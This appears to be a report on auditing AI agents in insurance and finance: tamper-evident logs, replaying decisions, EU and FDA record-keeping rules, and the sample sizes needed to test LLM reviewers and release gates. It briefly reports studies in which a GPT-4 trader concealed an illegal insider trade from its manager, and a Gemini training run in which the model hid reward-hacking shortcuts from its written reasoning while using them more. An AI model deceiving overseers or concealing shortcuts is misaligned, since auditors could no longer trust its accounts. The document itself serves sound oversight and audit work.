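
The chain can't prove that the log is complete either. Deleting entry 2 would break the chain, but a payment that bypassed the gate would leave it intact because the payment was never logged. To find such payments, the insurer has to compare the log with an outside record, such as the bank statement. Ren and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent's books show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. Better protection of the agent's books would not have revealed this discrepancy.

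### The agent's own account

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about an agent much as an auditor would. The weakest evidence is the agent's stated reasons and confidence, and they call its reasoning "a claim to test, not a record". Next, in increasing order of strength, are internal logs, reruns of the decision, inspection of the model's internals, and confirmation from an outside party such as a broker.

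Two experiments they cite support this. In one, researchers had GPT-4 play a trader who was expected to produce results, then gave it inside information. It usually made the illegal trade and seldom told its manager why. In the other, models classified financial data and explained which inputs had mattered, but their explanations didn't match what had driven the answers. A claims agent could write a misleading explanation without any intention to deceive, because the explanation is one more output that can be wrong.

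The written reasoning that a model produces before it acts can leave out important information, even though it might seem more candid than a report written afterwards. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

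Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a run that put a penalty on the model's reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the change.

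This was a small run that did not feed into any production model, and the percentages depend on how well Google can recognise shortcuts that the model's reasoning doesn't mention. Even at the end, the reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so reading an agent's reasoning is still a useful way to find problems. The absence of a mention is much weaker evidence that the agent took no shortcut. An auditor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the model was improving while its solutions were getting worse.

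An insurer that buys a model may not know whether the supplier's training put similar pressure on the reasoning. The insurer could also create that pressure itself, for instance by training its agent to write case notes that reviewers like. The log should keep the reasoning and label it as the agent's account, but the reasoning should not be used as grounds for passing a check.

### Replaying a decision

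Replay means running a decision again from the stored inputs. This is easy for a fixed-rule gate. The auditor loads rule version 14, enters £2,400 and £500, and gets £1,900 every time.

Replaying a model's part of the decision is harder. *Replayable Financial Agents*, an experiment that Ren and colleagues summarise, reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three finance tasks. Small models repeated their decisions almost perfectly but were only 20% to 42% accurate. The most advanced models repeated theirs between 50% and 96% of the time, with varying accuracy. A successful replay therefore shows that an agent is consistent but not that it is right, since an agent that misreads the same exclusion every time would also repeat its decisions.

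A failed replay is hard to interpret too. If the agent repeats its decision 90% of the time, an auditor who replays 50 payments should expect about five mismatches even if nobody has tampered with anything. A mismatch could also mean that the supplier has changed the model or that someone has changed an input. The auditor can't tell these explanations apart unless the record includes the exact model version, settings and inputs.

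Suppliers sometimes update the models they host without notice, so the version the insurer tested may no longer be the one running. They can also describe a version inaccurately. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which the knowledge of six models from 2026 ended three to six months earlier than the suppliers had stated.

Once a supplier retires a model version, nobody outside the supplier can replay its decisions. The insurer can partly guard against this by replaying a sample of decisions each month while the version is still available and storing the results. It could also use an open model and keep its own copy. If it has done neither, it can still feed the model's stored replies back through the harness and the gate to check whether they lead to the same tool calls and the same payment. This tests everything except the model.

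Replay is often most useful when the auditor changes one input. If the agent proposes £2,150 in nearly every run with last year's policy and £1,900 in nearly every run with the current one, the old policy caused the mistake. This works even if the agent's answers vary between runs, because the auditor compares how often each answer appears.

### What trading agents record

Ren and colleagues looked for ten kinds of evidence in published studies of trading agents. The agent's reasoning and its time-stamped inputs were the most common. Few studies linked orders to the reason or authorisation behind them, recorded human interventions, used external records, or reran decisions on identical inputs.

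Their test for reconstructing a decision requires five elements: the time-stamped inputs, the reasoning, the link from the order to its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. None of the studies recorded all five, and the most any study recorded was three. One of the studies that recorded three used a design that issues a one-time token for each authorised trade. It recorded the approvals and the policy version but not the reasoning.

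The survey covers research, which is often about whether agents make money, so a bank's live system may well record more. Ren and colleagues also describe their coding as provisional. Still, a firm that copies a published design should expect to add fields, and these tend to be the ones an auditor needs.

Good records still have to be read by someone, and agents act too often for people to read everything. Ren and colleagues propose an auditor made of three layers:

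- Ordinary software keeps the records, replays decisions and compares the agent's books with outside records.
- An LLM from a different model family sorts the cases and drafts findings. It can read the records but can't change them or the trading agent, and every finding has to cite the entries it rests on.
- A person in internal audit, or a supervisor, checks the cited entries and signs off.

With read-only access, the LLM can't alter the evidence, but it can still misread it. In an experiment that the survey cites, LLM monitors looking for misconduct relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. Removing the names cut their F1 scores by 8 to 18 points, and a simple trained detector did better. Tracing a failure to its source is even harder. In tests on teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

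Nobody has yet tested the proposed auditor as a whole. Ren and colleagues suggest planting known faults in a simulated trading history and counting how many of the affected decisions the auditor finds. An insurer could do the same with old claims before relying on such a tool.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the same dates as the duty on human oversight.

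Under the amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, a system already in use before the rules start to apply to its type is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A firm that regularly changes its agent's model and tools would be unwise to rely on this exemption.

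Many agents in regulated firms will fall outside Article 12. Annex III's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so a car-claims agent is probably not high-risk. Ren and colleagues note that algorithmic trading isn't listed in Annex III either.

Article 12 lists required log fields in detail only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. Article 12 also does not explicitly require changes to a log to be detectable. A firm could probably comply with it even if an auditor could not reconstruct a payment from the log.

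Providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. That minimum is too short for an annual audit. If an insurer deleted January's logs in July, its auditor could not test whether a check had operated throughout the year. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

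An older US rule for drug makers, 21 CFR Part 11, is stricter about changes to records. The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that capture every operator action that creates, modifies or deletes an electronic record. Changes must not obscure earlier information, and the firm must be able to give the FDA complete copies of its records. The firm must also validate its systems, including their ability to detect invalid or altered records (Code of Federal Regulations, 2003). A hash chain is one way to provide that ability.

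The FDA uses discretion in enforcing some of the Part 11 provisions on validation, audit trails and retention, according to *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a guide by the software company IntuitionLabs. The agency still enforces the separate rules that require drug makers to keep the records.

Part 11 refers to "operator entries", a phrase that fits a person better than an agent. If an agent edits a drug specification, the firm should log the change under the agent's own identity, because an employee's login would make it look like human work. A Part 11 audit trail would then show what the agent changed and when. It wouldn't necessarily show which documents or model version the agent used.

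Firms may eventually have a technical standard for what to log. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out requirements for logging events in AI systems and a common structure for the information. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, June 2026) reported that it had reached the final draft stage. The German standards body now refers to it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*), which suggests that the international version is finished or nearly so. The European version is still a draft, with publication listed for June 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*). A companion European standard has a listed date of May 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*). Until then, European auditors will have to judge an agent's log largely against the firm's own policy.

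### Privacy and retention

A complete record of a claim may contain medical reports, bank details and the customer's messages. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, in force (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under the GDPR, a firm may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, and customers can sometimes demand its erasure. But append-only storage is designed to prevent deletion, and removing an entry breaks a hash chain.

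The insurer can avoid much of this conflict by keeping personal data out of the chain. It stores the medical report in an ordinary database and puts only the report's fingerprint in the log. While the report exists, an auditor can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered it. The insurer can later delete the report without breaking the chain.

A fingerprint can still reveal a short piece of information, such as a birth date. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so anyone could calculate the fingerprint of each one and look for a match. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to the data before calculating the fingerprint, and the insurer should delete that number along with the data. Even then, a claim number elsewhere in the entry may identify the customer, so the log needs its own access limits and deletion date.

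Logging less also helps. The harness resends the history at every step, so a log that copies each message in full could store the same medical report 15 times. Storing the report once and having each entry refer to it is enough.

Deleting data always destroys some evidence. After the insurer deletes a medical report, its log can show that a handler opened the report and refused the claim, but nobody can repeat her review. The insurer must therefore choose a retention period longer than both the wait for the annual audit and the time customers have to challenge a decision, and document why it needs the data for that long. Refusing a £40,000 claim would justify a longer period than sending a letter to ask for a missing photograph.

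## How much testing shows that a variable check works?

A complete log can show an auditor that a reviewer model checked all 10,000 of the insurer's payments in November, but not how many wrong payments the model would catch. To measure that, the insurer has to test the model on payments whose correct amounts it already knows. The number of test payments it needs depends largely on whether the check is ordinary code or a model.

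### Testing an automated control once

Auditors can get by with very little testing of ordinary software. The PCAOB's AS 2201 reasons that entirely automated controls generally don't break down through human failure, so it allows a strategy called benchmarking. The auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline, and in later years may conclude that it still works without repeating the test. There are two conditions:

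- The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and the auditor keeps testing them.
- The auditor verifies that the control itself has not changed since the baseline.

To test the rule that sends any payment above £5,000 to staff, an auditor can read the line of code, submit one payment of £4,999 and one of £5,001, and know how the rule treats every other amount. The next year, the auditor mainly has to confirm that the gate still runs the same version of the rule.

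A baseline doesn't last for ever, even if the program stays the same. A program that calculates interest from a table of rates will give wrong results if someone puts wrong rates in the table. A control that assumes a file contains only positive amounts may stop working when the company starts to post credits there. AS 2201 sets no fixed interval for establishing a new baseline. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) considers three years generally appropriate, but says auditors typically can't benchmark controls in high-risk areas such as revenue.

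An LLM reviewer is automated, but its answers vary from run to run, so the reasoning behind benchmarking doesn't apply to it. It may pass a payment today that it would have stopped yesterday. One successful test shows that the model can catch an error but gives little evidence of how often it does.

The auditor would still need a sample of claims even if the randomness were removed. Suppose the insurer runs an open model on its own computers and always gets the same answer for the same claim. The next claim will have different wording, and nobody can predict the result by reading the model's parameters the way an auditor can by reading a line of code.

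It is also harder to confirm that nothing has changed. AS 2201 describes benchmarking as especially effective for purchased software that the vendor doesn't let customers modify. But the vendor of a hosted LLM can still change the model, even if customers can't. The insurer can limit the problem by separating the code that holds each payment until a review arrives from the review itself. An auditor could then benchmark the code and test the review repeatedly.

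### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a check has a true error rate of p. If the test cases are independent, the chance that it gets all n of them right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

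A check that fails 11% of the time would still handle 25 cases without a failure about one time in 20. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

The cases must also differ from each other. Running the same 100 claims 30 times shows how consistent the model is on those claims, which is what pass^k measures. It isn't equivalent to testing 3,000 different claims, because an exclusion that appears in none of the 100 remains untested.

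In Utah's acne pilot, for example, physicians review fewer prescriptions as the trial goes on. To move to the next stage, the company, Nolla, must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The targets include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

The first stage covers 100 patients, so even if none had a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The state learns even less about the AI, because two physicians independently approve every prescription in this stage and would presumably stop a dangerous one. A second stage of 500 patients with no serious events would lower that limit to 0.6%, or about 1 in 170. Serious harm from acne creams is probably rarer than that, so a fairly poor prescriber could meet this target. The short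 list of permitted treatments protects patients more than the target does.

The agreement target is more informative. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 89% to 98%. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of reaching the target.

In the third stage, a physician reads a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. (ASCO AI in Oncology describes the sampling as weekly.) If the system writes 300 prescriptions in a month and 2% are unsuitable, a sample of 30 has a 45% chance of including at least one unsuitable one.

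Doctronic, the company that renews prescriptions in Utah, has a better design in one respect, because it counts cases separately for each group of medicines. Its physicians review the first 250 requests in a group beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Separate counts make sense because success with blood-pressure drugs is weak evidence about asthma drugs, but they grow slowly. From January to September the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but 600 renewals without one would still be compatible with an adverse-event rate of 1 in 200, and the upper bound for any single group would be much higher.

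### A release gate with 150 questions

The scores checked at a release gate are usually neither perfect nor very poor. *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes a gate that grew out of work with a large bank. Langfuse, which published the article, sells the software the gate runs on, so the example is best read as a vendor's illustration.

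The gate put 150 questions about companies' financial filings to Claude Sonnet and required an accuracy of 85%. The model got 122 right, or 81.3%, and the gate failed it. The margin of error is roughly:

2 × √(0.813 × 0.187 ÷ 150) ≈ 6 percentage points

A slightly more accurate formula gives a 95% interval of 74% to 87%. The true rate could therefore be above or below 85%, so the result doesn't show whether the model meets the standard. Blocking the release was reasonable if the people who want to release a model have to prove that it is good enough, but "not shown to reach 85%" would describe the result better than "below 85%".

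A gate that only compares a score with a threshold will sometimes pass a model that falls short and fail one that is good enough. With 150 questions and a threshold of 85%, a model whose true rate is 81% passes about 11% of the time, and one whose true rate is 88% fails about 13% of the time. A bank that wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 85% should require about 136 right answers, or 91%. A score of 81.3% would be good evidence of a shortfall only if the test had at least roughly 400 questions.

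Retries weaken the gate further. If developers may try again with new questions after each failure, the 81% model has about a 43% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The insurer should keep the result of every attempt, including the failures.

Very small tests can find only obvious faults. De Jesus reports that new instructions raised Claude Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 100% on a ten-question sample, a difference of one question. De Jesus uses these samples for demonstrations and counts only full runs as evidence.

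The score also depends on how the software marks the answers. This gate accepts numbers within 5% of the right one, so it would accept a payment of £1,995 when the insurer owes £1,900. For questions without a numerical answer, the published code checks whether the model's output contains the first 20 characters of the expected answer. A correct answer in different words would count as wrong, so some of the 28 failures may be marking errors. Somebody should read a sample of passes and failures before relying on the percentage.

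Another gate in the article fails an agent that drafts messages to clients if any draft contains a prohibited phrase. This gate is stricter when more drafts are tested. An agent that writes such a phrase once in 500 drafts has a 98% chance of passing a ten-draft test and a 74% chance of passing a 150-draft test. A firm that allows no failures therefore has a reason to keep its tests short, so an auditor should ask for the number of cases as well as the result.

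### Measuring a miss rate with planted errors

A test of a reviewer must include many wrong payments, because those are the only ones where the reviewer can miss an error. If 2% of payments are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 errors. A reviewer that catches all 20 could still have a miss rate of 14%. To show a miss rate below 5%, the insurer needs to test the reviewer on 59 errors and have it catch them all. Staff would have to check nearly 3,000 payments to find that many errors.

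Planting errors is much cheaper:

1. Staff collect payments for which they have already worked out the right amount.
2. They alter some of them to reproduce mistakes the agent has really made, such as using last year's policy or reading an exclusion too narrowly. They change the agent's notes to match, so that the file looks as it would after a real mistake.
3. They mix these with unaltered payments and run the review with the same model, prompt and tools as in production.
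4. They count the misses among the altered payments and the false alarms among the others, separately for slips and misreadings.

If the reviewer misses 30 of 200 planted errors, its miss rate on errors of this kind is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%.

The test needs unaltered payments because a reviewer that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. It needs many of them because a reviewer that passes all of 100 correct payments could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%, which would hold up about 290 correct payments a month. De Jesus's test set for the drafting agent has seven requests that invite prohibited wording and three harmless ones. An agent that avoided prohibited wording on all seven could still produce it on 35% of such requests, and three harmless requests provide almost no information about false alarms. De Jesus intends the set to grow.

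A reviewer can look much better than it is if errors are more common in the test than in production. Suppose the test contains 200 wrong payments and 200 correct ones, and the reviewer misses 15% of the wrong ones and flags 5% of the correct ones. It flags 170 wrong payments and 10 correct ones, so 94% of its flags are justified. In production, where only 2% of payments are wrong, 26% of its flags would be justified.

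The test documents also have to resemble those in production. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) gives the example of a legal team whose AI found termination clauses accurately in clean PDFs but did much worse on scanned faxes. Suppose the insurer's reviewer misses 5% of errors in emailed invoices and 50% in scanned ones. If scans make up 10% of the invoices with errors in the test, the measured miss rate is 9.5%. If they make up 40% in production, the real rate is 23%. The insurer should measure the miss rate for each kind of invoice separately, with enough cases of each.

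Staff can only plant mistakes they have thought of, however large the test is. The insurer still needs to check a random sample of the real payments that the reviewer passed, as it would when measuring self-review.

KPMG highlights four of COSO's five ways to validate AI output (performance testing, multi-model validation, data analytics monitoring and third-party validation) and describes such methods as still evolving. Of these four, only performance testing directly measures a miss rate, and a planted-error test is one form of it. Third-party validation can help when a supplier discloses little, but a certificate based on other firms' cases provides little evidence of performance on this insurer's exclusions.

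### When to test again

COSO advises firms to reassess the risks before a significant change takes effect, including changes made by a vendor. The insurer should retest its reviewer for each new model version, prompt, tool (such as a different way to look up policies) or kind of case.

New kinds of case are the easiest to overlook because the software hasn't changed. If the insurer starts to cover delivery vans, its old test results include no van claims. In one of COSO's examples, a supplier's new contract template used unfamiliar wording, and the AI recorded "no discount". The team then added software that flags new templates.

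Frequent retesting is practical only if most of it is automatic. At the bank De Jesus worked with, staff took weeks to gather evidence by hand for an approval process designed for credit models that changed twice a year. The system had often changed by the time it was approved. In the automated version, moving a new prompt into production triggers the validation gate, and a failure blocks the release until someone looks at it.

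A retest should run the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose the old reviewer missed 30 of 200 planted errors and the new one misses 34. The totals are nearly the same, but the new version may have caught 15 errors that the old one missed and missed 19 that the old one caught. If most of those 19 involve exclusions, the insurer has a problem that it can't see from the totals.

KPMG reminds firms to consider whether a problem that led them to change the AI also indicates a deficiency in their controls. If a retest shows that the reviewer has overlooked a misread clause since March, a better prompt will protect only future payments. The insurer still has to find the payments already affected and tell its auditor.

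The date of a change also matters to the auditor because, under AS 2201, a new control must have operated long enough for the auditor to test it. If the supplier replaces the model in mid-December, an auditor who reports on controls at 31 December has two weeks of evidence about the new version. An auditor who wants to rely on the review for the whole year's accounts needs evidence about both versions. The insurer would benefit from negotiating a fixed version until the year end.

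A regulator can also write change control into an agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and any amendment needs written approval signed by all the parties, so the company can't loosen the protocol on its own. An insurer that copied the clause should state whether a new model version counts as an amendment.

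The insurer has to detect unannounced changes from results, and two sets of cases are better than one for this. Staff can test the reviewer on the same 200 planted errors every month and also recalculate a fresh sample of real payments. If the reviewer used to miss 30 of the 200 errors and now misses 50, the model, the prompt or the tools have probably changed. If it still misses about 30 but staff find more errors in the fresh sample, the claims or the agent's mistakes have probably changed.

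The fresh sample reveals a problem slowly. If the share of wrong payments among those that pass rises to 1%, staff who read 50 a month have a 39% chance of finding at least one error in the first month and need six months to reach 95%. Counting flags is faster. For a reviewer that normally flags 300 of 10,000 payments, chance moves the count by about 35 either way, so a month with 240 flags needs an explanation. The drop could be good news, since the reviewer also flags fewer payments when the agent makes fewer mistakes. COSO warns that routine monitoring may not reveal a gradual decline in accuracy, and recommends adding periodic audits with historical and hypothetical cases.

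De Jesus also adds failures from production to the test set once a person has supplied the right answer. This helps prevent the same failure from recurring, but a set full of past failures no longer resembles a normal month, so its score doesn't estimate the error rate in production. Staff may also adjust the prompt until it passes the familiar cases, so some cases should stay hidden from whoever writes the prompt. AS 2201 similarly requires auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them.

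### Human reviewers and small samples

It can seem unfair to require a model to pass 3,000 test cases when no claims handler has to. A claims handler's judgement also varies, yet an auditor may accept her review after looking at a few dozen files, and AS 2201 allows a control to be effective despite some deviations.

The complaint is partly right, but it mostly shows how little firms know about their human reviewers. If an auditor tests 25 of a reviewer's reviews and finds no deviation, the reviewer's deviation rate could still be 11%. The test also gives little evidence about her miss rate. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment would have passed a test of whether they had looked at every image. An insurer that measures its model's miss rate should also measure its reviewers'.

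There are still reasons to test the model more. The auditor has other evidence about the handler, such as her training and how her manager supervises her. She is also unlikely to become a different reviewer overnight, whereas a supplier can replace a model in an evening. The scale of a mistake differs too. If one of ten handlers misreads an exclusion, about a tenth of the claims are at risk, but a single model reads them all. (Ten handlers who learned from the same bad manual would be just as dangerous.)

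The insurer can also afford to test a model on more cases. At 2p a review, 3,000 cases cost £60, while a handler who spent ten minutes on each would need 500 hours. Most of the cost is in preparing realistic cases, and the insurer can reuse many of them for the next version.

Some checks need fewer than 3,000 cases. COSO suggests that firms may have to replace a single pass-or-fail measure with agreed tolerances on several measures, such as accuracy and data leakage. The insurer should set its tolerance before it sees the results, because the tolerance determines the size of the test. If it can accept a 20% miss rate on windscreen claims, a test with 14 representative errors is enough to show that the reviewer meets that tolerance, provided the reviewer catches all of them.
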